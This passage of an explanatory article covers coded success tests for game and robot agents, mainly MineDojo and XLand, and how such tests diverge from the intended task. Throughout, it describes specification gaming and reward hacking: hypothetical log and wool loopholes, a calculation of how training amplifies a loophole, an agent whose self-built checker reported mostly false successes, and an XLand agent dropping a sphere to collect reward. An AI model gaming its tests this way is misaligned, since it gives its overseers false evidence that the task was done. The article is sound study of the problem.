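# Success tests written in code as goals for open-ended game agents, and how they diverge from the intended task

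## What a success test is and how it can be wrong

A success test is a short program that reads the state of a game or simulator and returns true for "task done" or false for "not done". Papers also call it a success criterion, success condition, predicate or checker. Researchers who build game-playing AI write these tests to set tasks and to check whether the AI completed them. In Minecraft, where players dig, craft and build in a world of blocks, a test may check that the player's inventory holds eight logs. In NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters, it may check that a certain creature stands on the next square. The test returns true whenever its condition holds, which can happen without anyone doing the task its author intended.

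### Agents, states and histories

An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on reinforcement learning, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation of the world and picks an action, and the world changes. The state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In a game, this is everything the simulator stores, including inventory, positions, health, blocks and creatures. An observation may cover only part of the state. A success test can usually read more of it than the agent observes, such as the contents of a chest the agent has never opened.

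An episode is one run of the game from start to finish. Its history is the whole sequence of states and actions in it, which many papers call a trajectory. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as a function from states to probabilities over actions, so one policy can produce many different histories. Reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to increase the total reward.

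Many older test games came with a score that could serve as the reward. An open-ended environment has no single fixed objective, and researchers can set many different tasks in it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *MINEDOJO* that Minecraft, the usual example, has no particular reward to maximise and no fixed storyline. Someone therefore has to write down what counts as done for each task.

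### The accepted set and the intended set

In its simplest form, a success test is a function f from states to {0, 1}, where f(s) = 1 means "done". Fan and colleagues define their Minecraft tests this way. A test can also take the whole history as input, rather than a single state. Either way, the test divides all possible histories into those it accepts and those it rejects.

A test that reads single states must also specify when to read them, because the same code accepts different episodes depending on this choice. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robot learning, counts an episode as a success if the condition holds at any time step, so lifting an object for a moment is enough. A stricter protocol reads only the final state or requires the condition to hold for a set time. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set this time to one second when they repaired the tests of three robot simulators in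 *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*.

Call the set of accepted histories A. The intended task is what the author of the test wanted to happen, and the intended set I contains every history in which it does happen. No file holds I. A person has to look at what the agent did and judge. Two kinds of error follow:

- A **false pass** is a history in A but outside I. The test returns true although the intended task was not done.
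- A **missed success** is a history in I but outside A. The agent did the task and the test returns false.

A test is faultless when A = I. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this property outcome validity.

Both errors occur in practice. Song and colleagues examined the tests of 142 simulated robot tasks and confirmed 61 defects, of which 40 produced false passes and 21 produced missed successes. These tasks were in robot simulators, not games, but the tests have the same form. A test that omits a condition usually produces false passes. For example, one test for shaking a bottle accepted a bottle that the robot had lifted three centimetres and never shaken. Missed successes usually occur when a test adds a condition that the instruction lacks. One test rejected a stapler that lay on its mat as instructed, because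 it was turned by five degrees.

Some errors are unavoidable in a state test because it cannot distinguish two histories that end in the same state. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a task in which the agent files a dispute with a bank. The task's outcome test inspects the filed dispute, so it gives the same verdict to a run that skipped the required disclosures as to one that made them. Similarly, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that, for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the present situation captures what the designer wants. To fix a state test, the designer can record the missing part of the past by adding a counter to the state, or give the test the history.

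A coded test is hard to write for tasks such as "build a handsome house". For these tasks, researchers sometimes use a language-model judge, which decides from a description or images whether the agent completed the task.

### Eight logs, three tests

Suppose the task "collect eight logs" is intended to mean that the agent should chop eight logs from trees and pick them up during the episode. Here are three ways to write the test.

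```python
def inventory_test(state):
    return state.inventory["log"] >= 8

def gain_test(start, state):
    return state.inventory["log"] - start.inventory["log"] >= 8

def event_test(history):
    broken = [e for e in history.events
              if e.kind == "block_broken" and e.block == "log"]
    return len(broken) >= 8
```

The table gives the verdicts on six constructed histories. The game runs each test after every step, and the agent starts with no logs except where noted in the row.

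| What the agent does | Inventory test | Gain test | Event test | Intended task done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chops eight logs and keeps them | true | true | true | yes |
| Starts with eight logs and stands still | true | false | false | no |
| Takes eight logs from a chest | true | true | false | no |
| Chops one log, then puts it down and breaks it again seven times | false | false | true | no |
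| Chops eight logs, which fall into lava | false | false | true | no |
| Chops four logs, makes planks of them, chops four more | false | false | true | yes |

The inventory test has the most basic fault, since it can return true before the agent has moved. Published benchmarks have also passed agents that did nothing. Zhu and colleagues report that on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a program that returned empty responses passed 38% of the time and scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

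Subtracting the starting count removes that fault. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate old desktop software, makes a similar but stricter check on patient records, comparing the database before and after the run and accepting only the intended changes. But the gain test still doesn't check where the logs came from, so an agent can pass by taking them from a chest. The event test does record how the agent got the logs, which rules out the chest, but the agent can generate as many events as it likes by placing and breaking the same log repeatedly.

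Requiring an agent to pass both the gain test and the event test rejects every false pass in the table. But it also rejects the agent that did the task and made planks along the way, and it still accepts an agent that takes eight logs from a chest and then places and breaks one of them eight times. Joining any two tests with "and" can remove false passes but never add them, and the combined test misses every success that either test misses. The test's author can exclude the chest case by having the event test ignore blocks that the agent itself placed, but the game must then record who placed every block.

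### Four uses of one test

How much a false pass matters depends on what happens after the test returns true. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, makes this point about success detectors in general.

Some success tests are used only to compute a benchmark score, as in *SOLE-R1*, where the agent never receives the true success conditions during training. Each false pass in such a test counts a failed episode as a success and inflates the reported score.

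When the agent stops once the test passes, a false pass ends the attempt before the task is done.

When a success test decides whether the agent moves on to the next task or adds a newly written skill to its library, later work builds on the test's errors. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) measured the effect by corrupting a success detector's verdicts at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Errors at 10% did no harm. At the higher rates, false passes cut performance drastically, probably because the planner moved on from commands that the robot had not carried out. Missed successes did moderate damage, since a later check usually caught them. However, the experiment drew each error independently, while a real detector may go on missing the same success for a long time.

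Li and colleagues describe a worse case from SEAR, a benchmark in which coding agents practise simulated robot tasks. One agent built its own test of whether an object was in place and calibrated it on sixteen episodes. The test then reported 699 successes, of which 91% were false. Each reported success ended the attempt and was stored in the agent's memory as a fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

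The remaining use of a success test is as a training reward. A sparse reward is given only when the test returns true. Because that often gives the agent too little to learn from, designers may add a shaped reward, which rewards partial progress. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a system that generates tasks and their code, uses separate functions for success and reward. For a running task, the success function checks whether the agent has passed a certain point, and the reward function rewards forward speed and rhythmic joint movement.

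### Why training amplifies a false pass

A constructed calculation shows why the last use is the dangerous one. Suppose the agent can try two routes to the eight logs. The honest route, finding trees and chopping them, passes the test in 5% of episodes, and all those passes are real. A loophole, such as placing and breaking one log, passes in 40%, and all those passes are false. If the policy tries the loophole in a share x of its episodes, then

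pass rate = 0.05(1 − x) + 0.40x = 0.05 + 0.35x

intended success = 0.05(1 − x)

As x increases, the policy passes the test more often and does the task less often. The policy with the highest reward has x = 1, so it passes 40% of the time and never does the task.

A simple training rule gets there quickly. After each round, keep only the episodes that passed, and set the policy to reproduce the mix of routes found among them. The ratio of loophole to honest attempts then grows by a factor of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 per round. Starting from a policy that tries the loophole one time in ten:

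| Round | Loophole attempts | Pass rate | Intended success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 47% | 21.5% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 88% | 35.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 98% | 39.4% | 0.1% |

If the same test had been used only to score the starting policy, it would have given a success rate of 8.5% instead of the true 4.5%, and the error would have stayed at four points. When the test is used as the reward, a minor habit becomes nearly all of the agent's behaviour, while the pass rate seems to show steady improvement. Even a loophole used in only one attempt in a hundred at the start accounts for 84% of attempts after three rounds.

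*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the same kind of selection for language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. Behaviours that pass more often than average become more common, and the others become rarer. In the paper's simplest model, where answers are either right or wrong, accuracy rises towards 100% if right answers pass more often than wrong ones, and falls to zero if they pass less often. The log test is good by that standard, since every real success passes it. The loophole still becomes more common because the agent chooses a route, not an outcome, and the intended route seldom leads to a success that could pass.

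The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the pass rates stay fixed, but a real agent improves with practice. If the pass rate for honest chopping rose above 40% before the loophole displaced it, training would favour chopping. The second is that the agent happens on the loophole at least once. Rad and colleagues note that this kind of training cannot amplify a behaviour that the policy never tries.

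Measured results are often milder than a fall to zero. Li and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training a robot policy against a learned judge raised its real success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised how often it handled the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal did not significantly increase wrong-object failures.

### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

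The standard definition of specification gaming, from DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the specification is a reward or a score. Krakovna and colleagues add that the same behaviour can be good or bad, depending on what someone wants from the agent. An agent that finds the log-placing trick has shown someone comparing learning algorithms that its algorithm works, but it has failed someone who wants logs, and the fault lies in the specification. They also expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, since a strong learner may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

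Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is an older and broader idea, popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exams, where marks track knowledge until students want the marks badly enough to cheat. They also tested how often the law holds in reinforcement learning, using small artificial environments and randomly drawn pairs of a true reward and an imperfect stand-in for it. In 19.3% of the experiments, true performance rose and then fell as they optimised the stand-in harder. Optimising an imperfect measure therefore doesn't always make true performance fall, at least in environments this small. The log calculation gives a worse result than this rise and fall, because its honest route never improves and intended success falls from the first round.

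Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming and Goodhart's law, which both start with a faulty measure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a case where the reward is correct throughout training, but the agent still learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learns to reach a coin in a fixed place. When the coin is moved, the agent skilfully makes its way to the wrong spot.

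## MineDojo: 1,581 Minecraft tasks with success tests

Fan and colleagues released MineDojo, a platform for training and testing Minecraft agents, in 2022. Of its 3,142 tasks, 1,581 have a coded success test and 1,560 have none. The remaining task is to beat the game by killing the Ender Dragon, its final monster. The test code is public, so anyone can compare each task's stated goal with what its test checks.

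### The five parts of a task

Fan and colleagues define a task with a coded test as a 5-tuple, T = (G, 𝒢, I, f_S, f_R):

- **G, the goal**, is an English phrase such as "find material and craft a gold pickaxe".
- **𝒢, the guidance**, is a set of hints in English. The language model GPT-3 wrote it for many of the tasks. To bring a pig into the Nether, the game's underworld, it suggested putting the pig on a lead and pulling it through a portal.
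- **I, the initial conditions**, covers what the agent carries at the start, the terrain, the weather and so on.
- **f_S, the success test**, takes the current state of the world and returns 0 or 1.
- **f_R, a dense reward**, is optional. It takes the current state and returns a number, which makes it a shaped reward. Fan and colleagues wrote one for only a few tasks, because doing it well is expensive.

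Only the success function f_S determines whether the agent has succeeded, and the definition does not require f_S to match the goal. In the code, a success function takes slightly more input than in the formula. MineDojo passes it the game information from the start of the episode, the current information and the number of steps so far, so a test can measure a gain since the start of the episode as well as a total.

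### How templates multiply the tasks

MineDojo reaches 1,581 tasks by filling in templates. Its source code contains task descriptions with gaps and lists of words to fill them, and it generates one task for every combination. One list holds eight basic items, including apples, bones and logs. Another holds the quantities 1 and 8, and a third holds five kinds of terrain. A template with those three gaps would give 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 tasks of the form "Obtain 8 bone in swampland".

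The designers left out combinations that cannot work, such as farming certain plants in a desert, according to MineDojo's *Benchmarking Suite*, the documentation page for the tasks. The same page gives the size of each group in the table below, and the sizes add up to 1,581. (The download page for the MineDojo package gives a total of 1,572.)

Templates generate many tasks that share the same test code. The harvest tasks all call one checking function, with a different item name and quantity each time. This makes it practical to test so many tasks, but an omission in that function can affect hundreds of them.

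Much of the variety among the tasks comes from their initial conditions, which the success test may not check even when the goal mentions them. This is sometimes harmless because the world enforces the condition. According to MineDojo's *Task Customization*, when a task specifies a terrain, the entire world consists of that terrain. If the terrain is swamp, an agent that collects eight bones must have collected them in the swamp. But putting a sword in the starting inventory doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it, since the agent can put it away and use its fists.

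### What each test reads

| Group | Tasks | What the test reads | What it leaves unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 2 | Time since the agent last died | How the agent stayed alive |
| Harvest | 895 | Amount of each target item in the inventory | Tool, method and origin of the item |
| Tech tree | 213 | Whether the agent has used each target item | Whether the agent crafted it |
| Combat | 471 | The game's count of kills for each target creature | Weapon, armour and manner of the fight |

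The survival test is the simplest. A Minecraft day lasts 24,000 ticks of the game's clock, and MineDojo's code returns true once the time since the agent's last death reaches the target number of days. The documentation describes survival as hard because the agent grows hungry and monsters appear at night. Hypothetically, an agent could dig a hole, close it overhead and wait, and it would pass if it did not starve first. Whether that is a false pass depends on whether the task was meant to test finding food and self-defense or only staying alive.

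In tech-tree tasks, the agent must craft and use a tool or a piece of armour, according to the documentation. MineDojo's code gives a reward of 1 for obtaining the item and 10 for using it, and success requires one use of each target item. This is stricter than an inventory check, which an agent could pass just by holding the item. But the test doesn't check whether the agent crafted the item. In another hypothetical case, an agent that finds a wooden sword in a chest and uses it passes the task of getting from bare hands to a wooden sword.

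MineDojo's code accepts chainmail armour as a target in user-defined tasks, although the documentation notes that players cannot craft it. An agent can therefore pass such a task only with armour it did not craft. The difference between having an item and having crafted it has also caused false rewards in other Minecraft projects.

Combat goals often name equipment. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later Minecraft benchmark, reprints a MineDojo goal that asks the agent to hunt a sheep in plains with a diamond sword and a shield. MineDojo's combat test takes only the creature's name and the number of kills as input, so an agent that punched the sheep to death would pass. This example is also hypothetical, although the task's guidance is to hit the sheep "with your hand or a weapon".

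The kill counter can also fail to record a success. *MC-82298*, a report in the bug tracker of Minecraft's developer, Mojang, describes a player who punches a husk, a kind of zombie, into a fire. The husk burns to death, but the player's kill count does not rise. If MineDojo's version of Minecraft has the same bug, an agent could defeat a monster this way and fail the test. The report concerns ordinary play, not a MineDojo agent.

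Counters can also outlast an episode. Generating a new Minecraft world is slow, so MineDojo by default keeps the old world and only respawns the agent, which is about 100 times faster. The game's statistics then carry over. MineDojo stores their earlier values, which users are supposed to subtract when a test relies on statistics. If a user forgets, the test could count a zombie killed in the previous episode and return true before the agent has moved. The fast reset also doesn't regrow felled trees or fill in holes, so an agent that chops every tree nearby makes its next attempt at collecting logs harder.

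### Does "harvest wool with shears" check the shears?

It does not. MineDojo has four versions of the wool task, which differ in whether the agent starts with shears and whether a sheep starts nearby. In the version called `harvest_wool_with_shears`, the agent has the shears and must find a sheep. The words "with shears" describe the starting inventory. The harvest test in MineDojo's code receives the name of an item and a quantity, which for one block of wool gives this call:

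```python
simple_inventory_based_check(name="wool", quantity=1)
```

No argument specifies a tool. Players can get wool by killing an unsheared sheep or by crafting it from string. The table compares the test with two readings of the task across four constructed histories, where the agent always starts without wool.

| What the agent does | Test | Did it get wool? | Did it shear a sheep? |
|---|---|---|---|
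| Shears a sheep and picks up the wool | true | yes | yes |
| Kills a sheep and picks up the wool | true | yes | no |
| Crafts wool from string | true | yes | no |
| Shears a sheep but leaves the wool on the ground | false | no | yes |

The test gives the right result in every row if the intended task is only to get wool, but it gives two false passes and one missed success if the task is to shear a sheep.

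MineDojo's documentation suggests that shearing is the intended method. It describes the shears as a "required tool" and ranks the four versions of the task by difficulty on that basis. The version with a sheep nearby but no shears should be harder than the version with both, because the agent first has to make the shears from raw material. An agent that kills the sheep doesn't need shears, so the two versions become almost equally easy. A researcher might then take a high score as evidence that the agent had learned to craft shears when it had only learned to kill sheep. There is no documented case of a MineDojo agent using this loophole, which is inferred from the test's arguments and the rules of the game.

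One repair would be to require at least one use of the shears as well as the wool, as the tech-tree group's check does for its tools. That would reject an agent that only kills the sheep, provided the game counts shearing as a use. But shears also cut leaves, so an agent could still pass by cutting a leaf and then killing the sheep. A stricter test would count only wool that came from shearing, but the simulator would then have to record the origin of every block of wool. Someone would also have to decide which methods count for every other item in the harvest group. The shared function requires none of this work because it accepts any method.

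An inventory test can be adequate when the game offers only one way to get the item, which is not the case for wool. In MineDojo's dragon task, the goal is to defeat the Ender Dragon and obtain its egg, and the code checks for one dragon egg in the inventory. According to a comment in the code, the egg is a proxy for playing through the game because a player can get it only by defeating the dragon.

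### Why the test alone is a poor teacher

Fan and colleagues measured how much agents learn from a sparse reward on eight tasks with coded tests. They trained some agents with the success test as the only reward and others with a shaped reward they wrote by hand from the simulator's hidden state. All agents used the same network and learning method. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. The figure after ± indicates how much the runs varied.

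| Task | Success test only | Hand-written shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 62.8 ± 40.1 |
| Hunt cow | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 48.3 ± 35.9 |
| Shear sheep | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 52.3 ± 33.2 |
| Hunt sheep | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 41.9 ± 33.0 |
| Fight spider | 47.8 ± 33.8 | 87.5 ± 4.6 |
| Fight zombie | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 |
| Fight pigman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 |
| Fight enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |

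On the four animal tasks, agents that were rewarded only by the success test learned essentially nothing. A rate of 0.3% over 600 episodes is about two successes. To hunt a cow, an agent has to find it, walk up to it and hit it several times, and the reward stays at zero until the agent has done all three.

The spider is the exception, with a success rate near 48% for agents trained on the success test alone. This is probably because spiders come to the player, so an agent acting at random will sometimes kill one and start to learn from it. Shaping hardly helped against the enderman. On the cow and sheep tasks, results with shaping varied so much between runs that some agents must have learned the task well while others barely learned it.

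These results explain why designers usually add shaped rewards to a success test when they want to train an agent. These rewards require more code for each task, and an agent might collect them without finishing the task. Fan and colleagues tried to produce shaped rewards with less work by using MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a video of the agent matches the goal.

### Haunted houses and other creative tasks

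MineDojo also has 1,560 tasks without a coded success test, which it calls creative tasks. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of them, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the other 302 with GPT-3. They include making an automated mining machine, racing on the back of a pig and building the Eiffel Tower out of iron blocks. MineDojo defines each as a triple, T = (G, 𝒢, I), with no success test or reward.

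For tasks without a success test, MineDojo supplies a function that always returns false, because the software requires a function there. Its accepted set is empty, so it never produces a false pass but misses every success.

The task "Build a haunted house with zombie inside" shows why the designers gave up on writing success tests in code here. A programmer could check for a zombie with walls around it and a roof above, but a dirt box with a zombie in it would pass. If the test also required windows, a door and cobwebs, it would reject a convincing haunted house that had no cobwebs. No variable in the game state records whether a house looks haunted. It is also unclear what should count as a zombie. GPT-3's guidance for this task suggests building one out of blocks, which a test that searched for a living zombie would miss.

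Some creative tasks are easier to test. Two of them ask the agent to make a Nether portal, which in Minecraft is a frame of a fixed shape with special blocks inside it. Code could look for those blocks and check that they were absent at the start. The division between MineDojo's two kinds of task therefore depends partly on which tests its designers had templates for, and partly on which tests can be written at all.

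BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), a Minecraft competition, uses only tasks that people judge. According to MineRL, the software project that hosts its environments, human judgement replaces a reward function written in advance. The organisers wanted agents that people consider effective, which calls for learning from people's demonstrations, preferences between attempts or corrections. A coded test would have undercut this aim, because entrants could have trained on the test instead of learning from people.

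One BASALT task is to find a cave. The agent starts in open plains with an empty inventory, has up to 3,600 steps, and may not dig down from the surface. A coded test might check that the agent is underground with rock overhead, but an agent at the bottom of its own shaft would also pass. To enforce the ban on digging, the test would need the history of the episode and a definition of a cave that distinguishes natural hollows from dug ones. The agent must also end the episode itself once it is inside a cave, so recognising the cave is part of the task. A test that ended the episode automatically would remove that requirement.

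Fan and colleagues point out that human judgement takes more work. They recommend running 100 episodes per task, and their starter set contains 32 creative tasks, so people would have to watch 3,200 recordings to judge a single agent. BASALT could use human judges because it had only four tasks.

### Duplicates and impossible tasks

Zheng and colleagues went through MineDojo's task list before they built MCU and found three faults. The first is repetition, as in creative task 699, "make a nether portal", and creative task 1236, "build a nether portal". MineDojo's duplicate check compares the names of tasks that have coded tests, so it would not catch two wordings of the same creative goal.

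They also object that people could not solve many of the creative tasks, such as building a life-sized replica of "your house", a transport system for "your city" or a working calculator from redstone, the game's material for wiring. This criticism is too strong. Players have built redstone calculators, and elsewhere in the same paper Zheng and colleagues make the weaker claim that the transport system is an extreme challenge even for humans. The replica task has a different fault, which is that an agent has no house, so nobody could say what a correct copy would look like.

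Their remaining complaint is that only the tasks with coded tests are executable. An agent can in fact start a creative task in MineDojo, but the task's success function always returns false, so scoring the attempt requires another method.

MCU has its own list of 3,452 basic tasks and uses a model to grade the agent's results from video. Zheng and colleagues define each basic task by its goal alone, regardless of tools or method. When the method matters, they can add it as an explicit constraint, such as "bare-handed". This separates the two meanings that MineDojo's phrase "with shears" does not distinguish.

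The distinction can decide whether a task is possible. Zheng and colleagues give "mine diamond with a wooden pickaxe" as an example of an infeasible task, since that tool cannot mine diamonds. The task is indeed infeasible if the agent must use the wooden pickaxe. But if the agent only starts with it, and the test checks for a diamond in the inventory, the agent can make an iron pickaxe and pass.

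## XLand and human-made games: goals built from relations and sequences

MineDojo's wool test checks only an item's name and quantity. Other goal languages let a designer specify more. In XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds from DeepMind, a goal is a logical formula about how players and objects relate to each other at one moment. Researchers at New York University built a language for games that ordinary people invented, where a goal can also require events to happen in a particular order.

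### How XLand builds a goal

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) introduced XLand in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. Each world has floors at different heights and movable objects such as black, purple and yellow cubes, spheres and pyramids. Up to three players walk around and carry objects. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player from the world for three seconds.

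The smallest part of a goal is an atomic predicate, a function from the state to {0, 1} that checks one relation between two things. The relations are being near, being on, seeing and holding. For example, `near(purple sphere, opponent)` returns 1 when another player is close to a purple sphere. XLand has 212 such predicates, covering players, objects and floors.

A goal joins predicates with "and", "or" and "not". It consists of one or more options, each of which is a list of predicates that must all hold, and the goal is met when at least one option is. Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" can be rewritten in this form. If φᵢⱼ is the j-th predicate of option i, the reward in state s is

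r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option holds, and the maximum is 1 if any option does.

Short formulas can describe familiar games. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is `see(me, opponent)` and the hider's is `not(see(opponent, me))`. Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 predicates, used in goals with three options of three predicates each, allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

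XLand gives the agent a reward of 1 at every time step in which the formula holds. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play, so the maximum total reward is 900. The agent receives the formula as an input, together with its view of the world, but it never observes the reward.

Other environments with similar goals calculate rewards differently. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses XLand-MiniGrid, a simpler version of XLand on a flat grid, and rewards the agent only when it succeeds. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × t/T, where t is the step at which the agent succeeds and T is the step limit. With a limit of 256 steps, success at step 64 earns 0.775. The agent earns more by succeeding sooner, whereas in XLand it earns more by reaching the goal early and keeping it true.

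### One formula in three states

Stooke and colleagues give an example of a goal with two options. The agent must either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. The table evaluates this goal in three constructed states:

- **State 1:** The agent is holding the purple sphere, but the yellow sphere is far away and no opponent is in view.
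- **State 2:** The agent has carried the purple sphere to the yellow one. There is still no opponent in view.
- **State 3:** The agent has put the purple sphere down. An opponent in front of it has picked up the yellow sphere, which is still close to the agent.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds purple sphere | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent is near yellow sphere | 0 | 1 | 1 |
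| Agent sees opponent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opponent does not hold yellow sphere | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option "hold purple, near yellow" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Option "near yellow, see opponent without it" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | **0** | **1** | **0** |

If the agent stayed in state 2 for 300 steps and then moved to state 3, it would earn 300 and then nothing more. The reward does not depend on how the agent came to hold the purple sphere.

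### What the trained agents did on unseen goals

Stooke and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning on automatically generated worlds and games, none of which appeared in the test set. They left out goals that are always or never true, such as "see a purple sphere or do not see a purple sphere". They also ran a randomly acting agent on each proposed training task, and could discard the task if that agent scored well. This check takes little compute and can find goals so loose that an agent can meet them by accident.

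The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 world-game pairs with seven different co-players. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks in which it earned none and concluded that people could not have solved them either. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a certain floor. In another task, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

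An agent counts as earning some reward even if it is rewarded on only one step out of 900. Stooke and colleagues therefore also divided the agent's score on each game by an estimate of the best achievable score, which they derived from agents they had already trained. The final agent's median score was 112% of that estimate, and its 10th-percentile score was 82%.

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, on which the agent averaged 585 out of 900. It never earned a reward on some of these. In one, it had to bridge a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. In another task, it had to get a player that was following it to stand on a particular floor, and it failed until the researchers trained it on that task for about 30 more minutes.

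In one episode, the agent reached its goal by trial and error. The goal had three conditions: the black cube near the purple cube, the yellow cube near the purple cube, and the black and yellow cubes not near each other. The agent first brought the cubes together and looked at them. It then kept rearranging them until, after about 50 seconds, it happened to produce an arrangement that met the goal. It looked at the cubes again and stopped.

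The goal is harder than it looks, because one of the eight true-or-false combinations of the three relations meets it, but far fewer than one in eight of the possible physical arrangements do. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may fall back on such experimenting when it cannot work out a solution. This was one selected episode, so it does not show how often the agent behaves this way.

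The agent never observed its reward, so it had to recognise success from what it saw. Stooke and colleagues could tell from the activity of its neural network, with at least 80% balanced accuracy, whether the goal was currently met.

### When the formula is the whole goal

The reshuffling is not a false pass, though it may look like a shortcut. In XLand the agent receives no English instruction, only the formula that also determines its reward. If the formula is all that anyone wants, the accepted set and the intended set are the same by definition, so any way of meeting the formula is a correct one.

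That changes when the formula stands for an instruction. Suppose "near" means within 1.2 metres, and someone asks for the three cubes in a line with the purple one in the middle, which is how Stooke and colleagues describe the solution. An agent could put the black cube one metre north of the purple cube and the yellow cube one metre east of it. The outer cubes would then be √2 ≈ 1.41 metres apart, so all three conditions would hold although the cubes form a corner. This would be a false pass, because the person asked for a line.

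In a hand-written task called "Stop rolling", a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope. Stooke and colleagues describe the task as keeping the sphere from rolling to the bottom. The formula requires that the sphere is not touching the red floor at the bottom and that the agent is not holding it. An agent from the fourth of five training rounds lifted the sphere and let it drop, earning rewards for the brief moments it was falling. The final agent threw the sphere up the slope, blocked it with its body, and often pinned it against a wall for the rest of the episode.

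Both agents satisfied the formula some of the time, but only the final one did what the task's name suggests. The condition about holding was presumably there to stop an agent from carrying the sphere, but it did not rule out dropping it. Rewarding every step makes dropping less useful, because an agent gets only a few steps of reward from a falling sphere but keeps getting reward from a pinned one. If the task had given the full reward at the first success, as XLand-MiniGrid nearly does for a fast agent, a single drop would have been enough to get it.

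A predicate's name can also suggest an intention that its code doesn't capture. A later version of XLand, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), has a relation called `touching`, which is true when the physics engine finds two objects within one millimetre of each other. A pass can be false only if someone expects `touching` to have its everyday meaning rather than exactly what this code computes. The difference between what a test is expected to mean and what it checks can be large. In NetHack, an agent passed a test for being next to a certain character by hallucinating that character.

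### Games that people invented

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's intentions, whereas XLand starts from a formula. The researchers recruited participants online and let them explore a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and other objects. Each participant invented a single-player game with a scoring system and described it in English. They could then play the game and revise it. After removing duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, the researchers had 98 games and 382 recordings of people playing in the room.

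Davidson and colleagues translated every game into a program by hand. They based their language on an existing one for planning problems, adding to it when a game needed something it lacked. Each program has a section of gameplay conditions and a section of scoring rules. It may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends.

Most of the games used similar conditions. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 kinds of condition, ignoring which objects were involved, and the five most common made up almost half of all uses. One of these describes an object moving while nobody holds it, which is how the programs detect a throw. Half of the kinds appeared only once.

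Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the translation lost some of what people meant. They also left out games that required too much interpretation, so the 98 programs do not show that every invented game can become code. They doubt, for example, that "I want to do well in school" has an obvious program.

### Order and duration

An XLand formula reads one state at a time, whereas Davidson and colleagues' language has operators that apply to a sequence of states:

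| Operator | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `once` | A condition holds in one state |
| `hold` | A condition holds in every state until the next part of the sequence begins |
| `hold-while` | The same, and other conditions each hold at some point during that time, in a given order |
| `then` | The listed parts follow one another with no unexplained states between them |
| `at-end` | A condition holds in the last state of the game |

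With `hold-while`, a program can require a thrown ball to touch a ramp on its way to the bin. The scoring rules can count every time a sequence occurs, or count it only once for each object, so that throwing the same ball in five times earns no more than throwing it in once. `hold` can require a ball to keep moving until it lands, but it can't set a minimum duration, such as two seconds.

*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) uses a similar language to turn English goals for physics simulations into programs. One example goal is to pot the nine-ball in billiards without touching a cushion. The ball's final position doesn't show whether it touched a cushion on the way.

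Designers can also enforce the order of steps by changing the world's rules, without having the test check past states. The later version of XLand allows only one relation, or its negation, in each goal. For tasks with several steps, it uses production rules, which transform objects when a condition is met. If the goal is to hold an object that appears only after two others touch, the state in which an agent holds it is also evidence that they touched.

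### A throw as a state test and as a history test

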